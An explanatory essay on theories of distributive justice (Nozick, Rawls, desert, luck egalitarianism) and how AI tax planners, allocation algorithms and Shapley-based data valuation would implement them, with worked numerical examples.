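Nozick considered whether people might maintain a pattern voluntarily, without interference. He thought this unrealistic for three reasons. Maintaining the pattern would have to be what everyone wanted most, each person would need enough information to tell which of their actions would upset it, and people far apart would have to coordinate their actions. He pointed out that markets need no such shared aim, because prices carry scattered information and coordinate people who want different things.

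An AI system with access to everyone's accounts could supply much of the information and coordination needed to maintain a favoured distribution. When a fan paid a quarter to watch Wilt Chamberlain, the system could calculate the effect on the distribution and propose an offsetting transfer. But the fan might not want to keep the pattern, and Nozick would have objected to the system changing people's preferences even more than to taxation. Without such changes, some people would still upset the pattern, and somebody would have to decide whether the system could move their money without their agreement.

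Enforcement would also become cheaper. No tax office would pursue a million payments of 25 cents, but software could return 17.5 cents to each fan at the turnstile. Interference would then be less burdensome but more nearly continuous. Returning the money at the turnstile amounts to the immediate confiscation that Nozick asked about, and the system would have to monitor every purchase. A yearly tax on total wealth needs much less surveillance, so a designer who took the interference claim seriously might prefer it even if constant adjustment cost nothing.

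Automatic rules could partly meet Rawls's condition. A government might publish a formula that raises the tax rate by one percentage point whenever the richest tenth hold more than a stated share of wealth, and have a machine apply it without exceptions. The structure would then adjust to new circumstances, as Mack says it must, but by a rule that everyone could read beforehand. People would still not know next year's rate, because it would depend on what millions of others did in the meantime. The government could fix each rate a year ahead, but taxes would then follow the pattern less closely. An AI that redesigned the tax schedule whenever it found a better one would make it harder for Chamberlain to know, when he signed his contract, how much he would keep after tax.

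Even if the tax cost nothing to collect, nobody's purchases were watched and everyone knew the rates ten years ahead, Chamberlain would still play part of each game for purposes that other people had chosen. Nozick's charge that this makes them part-owners of him would be just as strong. Nozick also complained that patterned theories cover only who should receive things and leave out any right to give them. However efficient the system is, a fan who wants Chamberlain to have the whole 25 cents cannot give it to him. Whether the tax wrongs either of them depends on whether the fan had an unqualified right to his money and Chamberlain to his pay. Nagel denied that people have such rights, and better administration cannot settle that dispute.

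## What would an AI do if it followed an end-state rule?

If people have no unqualified right to what they hold, as Nagel objects to Nozick, something else must determine their shares, and an end-state rule is the simplest candidate. Suppose a flood destroys a town's houses and its land registry, and a relief agency arrives with 1,000 blankets. Its staff will ask who is cold without asking how each family came to have no blankets, because a child whose parents sold theirs in a fair bargain is as cold as a child whose parents lost theirs to a thief. The main reason for judging a distribution by its shape is this impartial concern for everyone's welfare, whoever they are and whatever happened before.

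The agency can also easily publish an end-state rule and the figures it uses, so anyone who suspects favouritism can redo the arithmetic. Under a historical rule, people would have to argue about events that left few records, and families with good lawyers would tend to win. An end-state rule suits a computer too, because a program that compares incomes needs only one number per person and no record of past owners.

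The blanket example makes end-state rules look more persuasive because nobody in the town had a claim to the blankets before they arrived. But a government that taxes Wilt Chamberlain's pay is distributing money he earned. End-state rules are therefore most persuasive for public services and most disputed for income. Researchers have built AI systems for both.

### From a theory to a formula

Economists often score distributions with a family of social welfare functions named after Anthony Atkinson. If x is a person's income and the sum (Σ) runs over everyone, the score is

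W = Σ x^(1−η) / (1−η)

At η = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so W is then the sum of the natural logarithms, Σ ln x.

The parameter η sets how much more an extra coin counts when it goes to a poorer person. For somebody with x coins, one more adds roughly x^(−η) to the score. If one person has 5 coins and another has 20, a small extra sum counts the same for both at η = 0, where W is the total. It counts four times as much for the poorer person at η = 1 and sixteen times as much at η = 2. So at η = 1 a program would move a small sum from the richer person to the poorer one even if administration took nearly three-quarters of it.

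As η grows without limit, the ranking approaches *maximin*, which scores a distribution only by its lowest income (W = min x). Programmers often use maximin to represent Rawls's difference principle, but the match is rough because Rawls was concerned with lifetime prospects and put basic liberties first.

The table scores the three distributions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scores are comparable only within a column.

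| | A | B | C | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 6.98 | −0.294 | 9 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 7.04 | −0.372 | 4 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 7.15 | −0.300 | 8 |

D2 has the highest plain sum, D3 has the highest sum of logarithms, and D1 is highest on the last two scores. The highest-scoring option changes when η is about 0.75 and again when it is about 1.72. A designer who tells a program to favour the poor therefore also needs to say how strongly, because the choice among the three depends on it.

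In the encyclopedia's story, A is B's slave in D2, free in D3, and still exploited like a slave for one week a month in D1. So as η rises from 0 to 2, A goes from slavery to freedom and then partway back. Maximin favours D1 over D3 for an especially bad reason. The lowest income is C's 9 in D1 and the 8 that B and C each receive in D3. If a program chose D1 over D3, C, one of A's exploiters, would gain one unit, and A would lose a week of freedom every month. The program could make this choice without any arithmetic error because A's freedom is not one of its inputs.

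A designer could fix this example by entering welfare instead of income. Maximin would favour D3 if the exploitation in D1 reduced A's 12 to the equivalent of 7, but it would still favour D1 if the reduction were only to 10. Somebody has to choose between those figures, and you couldn't tell from either figure that B and C were doing the exploiting.

### Planners that set taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues made the best-known attempt to have an AI optimise such a function in *The AI Economist* (2021; journal version 2022). They trained a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. An agent's utility rises with its coins, following the Atkinson formula for a single person, and falls with the work it does. A simulation lasts ten tax years. The planner sets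 a rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the agents share the revenue equally.

The agents and the planner are both trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each agent's reward comes from its own utility, and the planner's comes from social welfare. Training can easily become unstable because each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so the researchers let the agents adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn in earnest. The design improves on a table of fixed incomes because the planner has to allow for agents working less when they keep too little of their pay.

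In a simple economy with a single round of decisions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the longer game with four agents, it beat the Saez taxes by 8 per cent on one measure of social welfare and by 12 per cent on another. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 per cent gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity. The planner taxed middle incomes at the highest rates. It outperformed the other tax systems even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

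By the first measure, the Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes, but by the second the federal taxes often won. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking also depends on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. For example, the simulated high earners could not emigrate, as real ones could.

Zheng and colleagues call their first measure utilitarian, but it weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its pre-tax income, and a utilitarian would count everyone's utility equally. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of weights with up to 100 workers played by a language model. A worker's income in that simulation is skill multiplied by hours, so if one of two equally skilled workers chooses to work half as long as the other, that worker's utility counts double. The planner would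 give the same weight to someone half as skilled who worked full-time.

In one version of this simulation, workers also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. One worker has instructions to act as an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A planner that maximises total utility therefore has a reason to set lower taxes for people who resent them than for people on the same income who don't mind them, which is odd for a rule whose main attraction was impartiality.

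Zheng and colleagues' second measure multiplies equality by productivity. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, used a similar product to score a language-model government that taxed 50 language-model households over 120 simulated months. They define equality as 1 minus a normalized Gini coefficient, and productivity as average wealth. If both factors use the same wealth figures, and the normalization makes 1 the highest possible Gini coefficient, the product is a weighted average of household wealth, with weights that fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest household to 0 for the richest. The richest household could therefore double its wealth without changing the score. For three people, the weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the encyclopedia's distributions score in proportion to 28, 21 and 24, and D1 scores highest. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group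 Tax Game* (2026) also gives its government a product to maximise, production times the inverse of the Gini index.

Wang and colleagues report that their language-model government did best in the long run and that the free market did worst, with low productivity and unemployment above 10 per cent. In Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist simulations, the free market always had the highest productivity. The two groups measured productivity differently, but simulations can give different answers even on whether taxes raise or lower output. Neither result is good evidence about what a real tax would do, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying theirs to real economies.

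The most direct evidence that the objective decides the policy comes from *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), in which a language-model planner proposes taxes, tests them in a simulated US economy, and keeps the policy with the best results. When told to maximise national output (GDP), the planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than the same language model chose without the simulator. When told to maximise social welfare, the same planner chose higher and more progressive taxes than the model without the simulator, and final-year welfare was 34.40 per cent higher while output was 11.11 per cent lower.

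Language models can also divide goods without an explicit formula. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller models, with each task standing for a work opportunity. The researchers multiplied how equally the tasks were distributed by the number of successes per unit of cost. The best model scored 30.13, below the 36.46 scored by a rule that always chose whoever had received the fewest tasks. Random assignment scored 27.63, which was better than 15 of the 20 models. Most of the models gave more work to strong performers, but threats or temptations in the prompt made them share it more equally. *Fair Like Us?*, by contrast, found that language models prefer stricter fairness than people do, and that they are also sensitive to framing. The two studies set different tasks, so both findings may be right. A designer who wants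 a particular end-state rule would do better to write it down than to rely on a model's defaults.

### Scarce public services

Public agencies already ration organs, hospital beds and housing, and they seldom do it by maximising a social welfare function. The philosopher Jon Elster studied the principles that particular institutions use to allocate particular goods, which he called *local justice*. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) turns three of these principles into rules a program can follow. Each rule uses a number w for how well off a person is.

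A hospital has one intensive-care bed and three patients. The bed would raise Ana's chance of survival from 10 to 30 per cent, Ben's from 40 to 75 and Carl's from 85 to 95. If the hospital prioritises the greatest need, meaning the lowest chance of survival without the bed, Ana gets it. If it prioritises the best final outcome, meaning the highest chance of survival with the bed, Carl gets it. If it prioritises the greatest gain, Ben gets it, which also saves the most lives on average.

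Das finds all three principles in use. Homelessness services in most of the United States prioritize the most vulnerable, some selective schools admit pupils who are already outstanding, and battlefield medics treat the people they can help most. Transplant programmes commonly put the sickest patients first, although operating earlier on healthier patients might give better results overall. Das explains that people would otherwise fear being abandoned if they became very ill. A formula that added up only patients' outcomes would leave out that fear.

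Elster's list also includes waiting time, which Das sets aside. A queue is a small-scale historical rule, because a program that follows it must record when each person arrived. So even an agency that distributes its own goods may need some facts about the past.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares serving the highest-ranked category first with giving every category a fixed share. It shows that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as the budget shrinks, an effect that can be easy to miss when goods are plentiful.

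Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that better predictions widen such gaps. Suppose two equally large groups differ in average risk by half a standard deviation, and an agency can help only 1 per cent of people. In their model, a perfectly accurate ranking makes a member of the higher-risk group about 3.9 times as likely to get help. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with real risk within each group, the figure falls to about 1.3, because errors send more of the help to the lower-risk group. They found the same tendency when they added noise to risk scores for Toronto child-welfare cases and American breast-cancer patients.

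Whether this is a problem depends on what the score measures. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death than white patients, so a more accurate ranking would send more help to Black patients. Anyone who thinks help should go to those who need it most should welcome that. The wider gap is an objection if the score tracks something other than need, or if the two groups ought to have similar chances regardless of their needs.

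### What computability leaves open

A program can calculate W for any η, but economic data cannot show which η is right. The letter often stands both for how quickly money loses its value to a person and for how much more, if at all, a unit of welfare should count when it goes to someone worse off. Economists can estimate the first from how much the person would pay to avoid a risk, but the second is a moral question.

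Most of these functions also require comparisons between people. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, note that an egalitarian rule needs a scale on which the size of differences is meaningful and a unit means the same for everyone. For simplicity, they assume that the same amount of a resource is equally valuable to everyone. This assumption fails when, for example, illness makes a resource more valuable to one person than to another. The AI Economist avoids the problem by giving all its agents the same utility formula, which nobody can do for real people.

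When η = 1, the ranking of distributions doesn't depend on the units used for each person's scores. Ranking by the sum of logarithms is equivalent to ranking by the product of everyone's scores. Measuring Ana's scores in units ten times smaller makes every product ten times larger, so the ranking stays the same. But the program still needs a zero point for each person, and ease of measurement is a poor moral reason for choosing η = 1.

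In practice, agencies use proxies. Das mentions quality-adjusted life years for medical treatment and questionnaire scores for vulnerability to homelessness. Once people know that a score decides who gets housing, they have a reason to change their answers, as some in Los Angeles reportedly have. Audits can discourage lying, but they require the agency to investigate facts about people's lives, which makes the rule harder to run than it first appeared.

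Somebody must also choose the function. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided who would receive dialysis, and it relied heavily on its members' own ideas of social worth. Das describes newer methods that learn rules from the people affected and combine those rules by voting, and Democratic AI presents a system trained on players' votes. But in one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, two of three workers repeatedly elected each other as tax planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

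### Gabriel's Rawlsian case

Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that developers may not choose whatever function they like. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, and Gabriel argues that AI systems now help to run it by influencing who gets bail, loans, insurance and public housing. He concludes that principles of justice should apply to these systems, both because they affect whether many separate choices add up to the concentration of wealth that Rawls feared and because they profoundly affect people's prospects.

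On this view, an AI system in such a role must respect basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It must also make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could, not just better off than they are under the status quo. A private company's goals can't justify the system, because citizens must be able to know and accept the principles behind the institutions that shape their lives.

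This last requirement is difficult for AI planners to meet. Zheng and colleagues admit that they can't intuitively explain their planner's tax rates. A citizen could read the planner's welfare function and still not know why it set the highest rates for incomes between 39 and 160 coins. Publicity counted in favour of end-state rules, but citizens who understand the formula may not understand the policy an AI derives from it.

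A Nozickian will reject Gabriel's argument because it relies on Rawls's principles. But a Rawlsian can also doubt whether the difference principle applies to one system at a time. Suppose one lending program does the most for its poorest applicants, while another earns more profit, and taxes on that profit would help poor people more. The first program is better when judged alone, but the second may be better as part of the whole structure. Gabriel replies that later payments cannot make up for some losses, particularly lost self-respect. This is plausible for someone whom every lender turns away, but less so for someone charged a slightly higher interest rate. To weigh the two programs properly, a designer would also have to predict how future governments will spend the tax.

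## Can shares follow what people deserve, and could a machine judge it?

The AI Economist's planner leaves high earners some of their pay because they would otherwise work less. Its decision doesn't depend on whether they deserve the money. Many people would think this misses the point of justice. John Stuart Mill thought that most people's clearest idea of justice is that each person should get the good or evil they deserve.

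### Deserving and being entitled

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a wealthy man with two grandsons. One is rich and vicious and never treated him with respect, while the other is poor and was always caring. The man leaves everything to the vicious grandson, who is entitled to the fortune but doesn't deserve it. The caring grandson may deserve at least part of it but isn't entitled to any.

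The encyclopedia entry uses "entitled" for claims under a society's actual rules, whereas Nozick uses it for a moral right, which people can have regardless of the law. The vicious grandson is entitled in both senses if his grandfather acquired the money justly.

Nozick took the contrast between deserving something and being entitled to it from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Babcock explains in an essay for Libertarianism.org. For Feinberg, deserving something is a reason for getting it that other reasons can outweigh, but being entitled to it is normally reason enough.

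A desert claim has three parts: a person, the thing deserved, and the fact about the person that makes them deserve it (the desert base). For example, a student deserves a high grade for excellent work. The right desert base for pay is harder to find. Suppose Ana and Ben pick apples together and have $120 to share. Ana picks 80 baskets in 4 hours. Ben picks 40 in 8 hours, and he has a bad back, so each hour is twice as unpleasant for him as for her.

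| Desert base | Ana | Ben | Ana's pay | Ben's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (baskets) | 80 | 40 | $80 | $40 |
| Effort (hours) | 4 | 8 | $40 | $80 |
| Burden (hours × unpleasantness) | 4 | 16 | $24 | $96 |

David Miller links desert to the results a person is responsible for, so his view is closest to counting baskets. Feinberg thought desert could justify unequal incomes only as compensation for greater burdens or needs, a view that favours Ben. George Sher's work suggests that different values support different desert claims. For example, a rescuer deserves a reward because courage and human life are valuable, and a student deserves a high grade because academic achievement is valuable. On Sher's approach, there may be no single right basis for every kind of pay.

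Fred Feldman denies that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. He argues that diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, though they did nothing to cause their illness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the possible reply that justice can require compensating such people even if they don't strictly deserve it. The diners are owed compensation either way, but Ben's case is harder because his claim to $96 depends on a bad back that he didn't choose. On a strict view of responsibility, his claim is not a desert claim.

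### Putting desert into a formula

If someone could quantify what each person deserves, a program could maximise a score that accounts for desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests two formulas on a simple case. Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and has 100, and you can give 10 more units to one of them.

The first formula multiplies each person's welfare by what they deserve and adds up the results. Helping Smith gives 10 × 10 + 100 × 20 = 2,100, and helping Jones gives 110 × 20 = 2,200, so the program would help Jones, who already has five times what he deserves. The second formula subtracts from each person's welfare the gap between that welfare and what they deserve, then adds up the results. Helping Smith raises this total from 10 to 30, while helping Jones leaves it at 10.

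The second formula has a different fault. Eric Carlson holds that equally deserving people should do equally well, but the formula can give equal and unequal splits between them the same score. If two people deserve 10 units each and there are only 10 to share, giving them 5 each scores 0, and so does giving one of them all 10.

Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) is the fullest treatment of these questions. Kagan thinks that, as far as desert goes, it is best for each person to get exactly what they deserve. If someone deserves to do well, giving them too much is better than giving them too little by the same amount. Kagan also compares people with each other. If Jones has more than he deserves and nobody can change that, Smith should have somewhat more than he deserves too. A program could apply any of these rules, but someone would first have to supply a number for how much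 each person deserves.

### Talents nobody earned

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, doubts that anyone could supply those numbers. The market value of Ana's picking depends on how many people want apples and how many others can pick them, but her moral worth does not depend on either. Effort seems closer to what people deserve, but how hard people try depends partly on their abilities and alternatives, and Rawls sees no way to correct for the good fortune of those who find it easier to try. He calls rewarding desert "impracticable". He also takes it as a fixed point of our moral judgments that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society.

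Nozick objects that Rawls leaves out people's choices about how to develop their talents. Rawls can leave them out only by attributing everything noteworthy about a person to outside causes, which is awkward for a theory that puts so much weight on human dignity and choice.

Nozick's second reply is that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". If they did, we would have to trace each person's desert back to before they were born, and nobody could deserve anything. He adds that "morally arbitrary" can mean either that there is no moral reason why Ana has a talent, or that nothing of moral importance follows from her having it. Our capacity to make choices is a genetic accident, so it is arbitrary in the first sense, but much of moral importance follows from it.

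Nozick is right that what makes someone deserving need not itself be deserved, so an unearned talent doesn't cancel desert altogether. But his argument doesn't show how much talented people deserve. Suppose Ana picks faster than Ben only because she is taller. Ben can agree that she deserves something for her work and still ask why her height should earn her twice as much as he gets.

Nozick doesn't try to answer this, because he doesn't think shares should follow desert either. He argues instead that people are entitled to what they produce with their talents if they violate nobody's rights in having or using them. In a footnote, he grants that someone who believes others have a right to what those people produce will reject his premise.

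Rawls's practical objection also still applies. Even if effort is a good basis for deciding what people deserve, somebody has to separate it from the luck that made it easier, as luck egalitarians also try to do.

### What institutions promise

Rawls replaces desert with *legitimate expectations*. People who do what just rules encourage acquire claims to whatever they were promised under those rules, and these claims don't depend on how virtuous they are. He thinks organizing a society to reward virtue would be like setting up property to punish thieves. For Rawls, the purpose of higher pay is to cover the costs of training and to attract people to where society most needs them.

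Others think people can deserve things even where no institutions exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the last person on Earth, who builds a shelter and grows crops. It is natural to say that she deserves the benefits. Actual rules also can't create desert by themselves. A slave society might have a rule requiring strong people to work without pay, but nobody deserves that.

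Rawls can accept the point about slavery, because legitimate expectations arise only under just institutions. Samuel Scheffler reads him as allowing that people deserve whatever the principles of justice would give them, even if actual institutions give them something else. Critics think this gets the order backwards, because they hoped to use desert to work out what justice requires.

T. M. Scanlon also asks what justifies an institution that pays some people more than others. If the answer appeals to something other than desert, desert is no longer the basis of the theory. The Stanford entry suggests that citizens might deserve such an institution because they need it to flourish. But then the justification seems to rest on need, even though it is stated in terms of desert.

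A machine can honour legitimate expectations far more easily than it can judge desert. If a farm promises in spring to pay $1 a basket, the payroll program needs only the autumn count. Ana picked 80 baskets, so she gets $80, however much her height helped. If the farm switched to paying by the hour after the harvest, she would lose $40, much as she might under a retroactive tax.

### When two parties need each other

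It is easy to count the apples each person picks, but harder to measure contributions when people produce something together. Suppose a developer can make 20 alone, data owners can make nothing alone, and together they make 100. A contributor's *marginal product* is the amount output would fall if that contributor left. Output would fall by 100 without the developer and by 80 without the data owners. Those marginal products add up to 180, so an output of 100 is not enough to pay both in full.

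Nozick asks why people who make an identifiable extra contribution shouldn't have an extra entitlement, but he sets aside cases where people have made an "inextricably entangled joint product". The developer and the data owners have made a product of this kind.

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed crediting each contributor with what they add when contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

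| Order of arrival | Developer adds | Data owners add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first | 20 | 80 |
| Data owners first | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 40 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a joint gain that satisfies four axioms. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) states them for data. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole gain. Under *symmetry*, two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share. The *dummy player* axiom gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing to any group. Under *additivity*, a person's share of two combined projects equals the sum of their shares of each.

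These axioms settle the dispute between Ana and Ben in favour of contribution, even though they look neutral. Someone who spends ten years on data that improves no model gets nothing, and someone who inherits a useful dataset gets as much as someone who works hard to gather an equally useful one. A thief with a stolen copy would get the same amount, because the formula has no input for how anyone acquired the data.

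The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the data owners split into two groups. If the developer needs data from both, each group gets about 26.7 and the developer gets 46.7, so the owners gain about 13 in total by splitting up. If data from either group is enough, each group gets only 13.3 and the developer gets 73.3. With 99 separate owners, any one of whose data is enough, the owners get 0.8 in total.

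So an owner's share can shrink because other people hold similar data, which raises Rawls's objection about supply and demand again. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies how one owner's value changes as the number of other owners grows. The same problem would arise for the argument that members of the public deserve a share of AI profits because models learned from their writing.

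### Paying for data

*Data Shapley* treats each record in a dataset as a contributor and measures a group of records by how well a model trained on them performs. N records form 2^N possible groups, so programs usually estimate each record's value by sampling. Researchers have proposed such methods for sharing royalties from generated content and revenue from medical datasets.

Diehl and Wilson (2025) show in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that payouts can depend heavily on easily overlooked choices. Suppose an analyst fits a standard regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The method doesn't work with fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley formula needs a value for every group, however small. The analyst could use a different method for small groups or treat them as worthless. Both options are defensible, and neither changes the final model. On a credit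 dataset, they varied the group size below which groups counted as worthless. For the median record, payouts under the best and worst settings differed by about five times the average payout. For some records, the difference was up to fifteen times the average.

The developer's share also depends on the scale of the performance score. If 20 and 100 are dollars of profit, the share is 60 per cent. But if they are marks for accuracy, somebody could just as well use their square roots, about 4.5 and 10. Models would still rank in the same order, but the developer's share would rise to 72 per cent. Diehl and Wilson found that rescaling the score in this way also shifts payouts on real data. They point out that a dishonest valuer could, with little extra effort, search the defensible options and pick the one that pays favoured contributors most.

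Rival methods avoid some of these problems. Data Banzhaf gives small groups less weight, so it is much less sensitive to how analysts treat them, but its rankings are about as unstable as Shapley's under the other changes. Leave-one-out valuation removes one record at a time from the full dataset, so it needs no small groups, but it gives nothing to either of two identical records if one would have been enough. Beta Shapley drops the efficiency axiom, so its values need not add up to the total, which makes them awkward to use for dividing a fixed sum.

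*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how the values can also change with noise in the records used to test the model and with how well those records cover borderline cases. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) also cites a finding that Data Shapley may select training data no better than chance unless the performance measure meets certain conditions. This is a weaker objection to using Data Shapley to set pay, because selecting data for a future model is a different task from rewarding people for data already used.

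Diehl and Wilson conclude that the axioms gain practical legitimacy only when the people affected agree on how to define and score the hypothetical cases. Contributors could agree on a scoring rule before they hand over their data, but then the agreement would justify their shares. Those shares would be legitimate expectations rather than a measure of what each contributor deserved.

### What a machine could find out

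David Hume thought that distributing goods by merit would destroy society, because people judge one another's merit badly and overestimate their own. A machine might partly overcome this problem. It can record output and hours cheaply with sensors and logs, and it can estimate some causal contributions by experiment, for instance by switching off one engineer's feature for a random half of customers and comparing sales.

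Effort is harder to measure. If Ana were fitter than Ben, a heart monitor would show her pulse rising less than his even if they worked equally hard. Sacrifice depends on what a person gave up, and no sensor in the orchard would detect it if Ben missed an afternoon with his sick father. The program could ask him, but he could exaggerate, as people can on the housing questionnaires.

Intentions raise a similar difficulty. Two people may give the same sum to a hospital, one out of concern for the patients and the other to impress a client. A language model that read their private messages might distinguish their motives, but only until people learned about it and began writing messages to influence its judgment.

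People can game simple measures as well. If the farm pays by the basket, pickers have a reason to leave baskets half full, and if it pays by the hour, to slow down. The farm can prevent both with closer monitoring, but critics of desert already object that judging it is expensive and invades privacy. AI would reduce the expense, but probably by collecting much more information about people's lives.

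Predicting what someone will do would not settle what they deserve. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish predicting a fact about someone from deciding what they should get because of it. A program might predict from Ana's record that she will pick 500 baskets next year. That is a good reason to hire her, but most desert theorists hold that people deserve things only for past or present facts about themselves. Feldman and Schmidtz allow some desert to rest on future performance. Even on their view, Ana would deserve something for what she went on to do, and the program can only forecast that.

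Even with perfect information, a machine would need somebody to decide what counts as merit. Citizens disagree about that, and Kuppler and colleagues note that a state might be objectionably paternalist if it enforced one controversial answer. Ana could also object to an accurate score of her courage or her devotion to her family, because she agreed only to let the farm count her baskets.

Defenders of desert can answer much of this by applying it only in small settings. A prize committee or a farm can say in advance what it rewards, and people who dislike the criterion can often go elsewhere. Individuals can also consider desert when they give away what they own, which the entitlement theory allows. The grandfather presumably knew which grandson had been kind to him. If he had left his money to that grandson, a machine could have carried out the will by reading the name in it, without judging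 who deserved the money.

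## Can a rule correct for luck and still respect choice?

A luck egalitarian could object to the grandfather's will without asking which grandson was kinder. On this view, the inequality is unjust because the caring grandson is poorer through no choice or fault of his own. Anderson (1999) named luck egalitarianism while attacking it in *What Is the Point of Equality?* Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, trace the view to two 1981 articles by Ronald Dworkin, who disavowed the label. Cohen thought Dworkin had done egalitarians a considerable service by adopting their opponents' most powerful idea, that people are responsible for their choices.

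The view combines historical and end-state principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* separates the view's concern with luck from the distribution it would favour if luck were set aside, which is usually equality. To apply the view, someone has to find out which inequalities came from past choices and then equalise the rest. Suppose Ana has 7 coins and Ben has 3. If Ben lost 2 coins to Ana in a fair bet, she may keep them. If a storm blew 2 of his coins out to sea and washed 2 unowned ones up at her door, she should give him 2. Under the entitlement theory she could probably keep them, since Nozick denies that luck weakens entitlements.

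Dworkin calls the bet *option luck*, the result of a deliberate gamble that a person should have anticipated and might have declined. The storm is *brute luck*. Other cases are harder to classify. Brouwer and Kloeg describe a motorcyclist, Bert, who rides recklessly and crashes, although he would have crashed even if he had ridden carefully. Bert should bear the cost if option luck means whatever people choose, but not if it means whatever they control. A log of his speed would be enough to apply the first test, but the second requires knowing whether he would have crashed anyway.

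### Clamshells and insurance

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 shells each. Ana buys the field for 100, and Ben buys the boat for 60 and the hut for 40. Each could have afforded what the other bought, so neither prefers the other's purchase. The division passes Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody prefer anyone else's bundle of resources. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that the test and the auction have no conceptual connection. Two identical bundles would pass the test without any bidding.

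Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* point out that the result may not last. If Ben is richer after a year because he fished for longer hours, Ana has no complaint. But he may instead be richer because lightning burnt her crops. Dworkin uses insurance to deal with such losses. If Ana could have insured the field on the same terms as everyone else and declined, her loss counts as option luck.

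Nobody can insure against being born blind, so Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought if they had known the odds but not their own fate. Suppose one person in ten is blind, and all ten would have paid 5 for a policy that pays out 50. The state then collects 5 from everyone and pays 50 to the blind person. Anderson notes that people with a very rare disability might get nothing, because hardly anyone would have insured against it, and that a cautious blind person might get help that a daring one would not. Using the average person's choice would treat the cautious and the daring alike, but the payment would then no longer follow each person's own attitude to risk.

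Dworkin keeps talents out of the auction. If other survivors could bid for Ana's labour, she would have to pay more for her free time the more valuable her skills were, and she might have to spend her life in her best-paid job. Dworkin thinks this would enslave the talented. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) replies that leaving labour out creates an inequality egalitarians cannot justify. The exemption protects something like self-ownership, although Ana must still pay taxes to fund the insurance.

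Other luck egalitarians want to equalise something different. Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, so that everyone would reach adulthood with options offering the same expected welfare. Cohen preferred equal access to advantage, which includes resources and welfare. He objected that Arneson's rule would make Tiny Tim give up his wheelchair to Scrooge if Tim could be happy without it and the money it cost would console Scrooge.

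### Roemer's percentiles

The economist John Roemer turned the distinction between luck and choice into a procedure that a government, or a program, could follow. In *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as wages or life expectancy.
2. List the circumstances for which people are not responsible, and sort people into *types* that share them.
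3. Rank the people within each type by effort.
4. For each possible policy, find the worst-off type at each rank and record its outcome.
5. Average those outcomes over all ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average.

In symbols, if v(t, p, φ) is the outcome for people of type t at rank p under policy φ, the procedure chooses φ to maximise

∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, p, φ) dp

Roemer uses ranks because circumstances affect how hard people try. Suppose effort in an advantaged type is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and in a disadvantaged type from 0.25 to 1.25. Someone in the disadvantaged type with an effort of 1.25 has tried harder than everyone else in that type, but would be ahead of only a quarter of the advantaged type.

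In this invented example, an official chooses among three school policies for two equally large types, children of poor families and children of rich ones. The figures are adult wages, in thousands, for the lowest, middle and highest thirds of each type, ranked by effort.

| Policy | Poor | Rich | Average wage | Lowest wage | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal spending per child | 10, 16, 22 | 26, 38, 50 | 27 | 10 | 16 |
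| B: more teachers in poor areas | 12, 22, 35 | 20, 28, 36 | 25.5 | 12 | 23 |
| C: remedial classes in poor areas | 15, 18, 21 | 20, 28, 36 | 23 | 15 | 18 |

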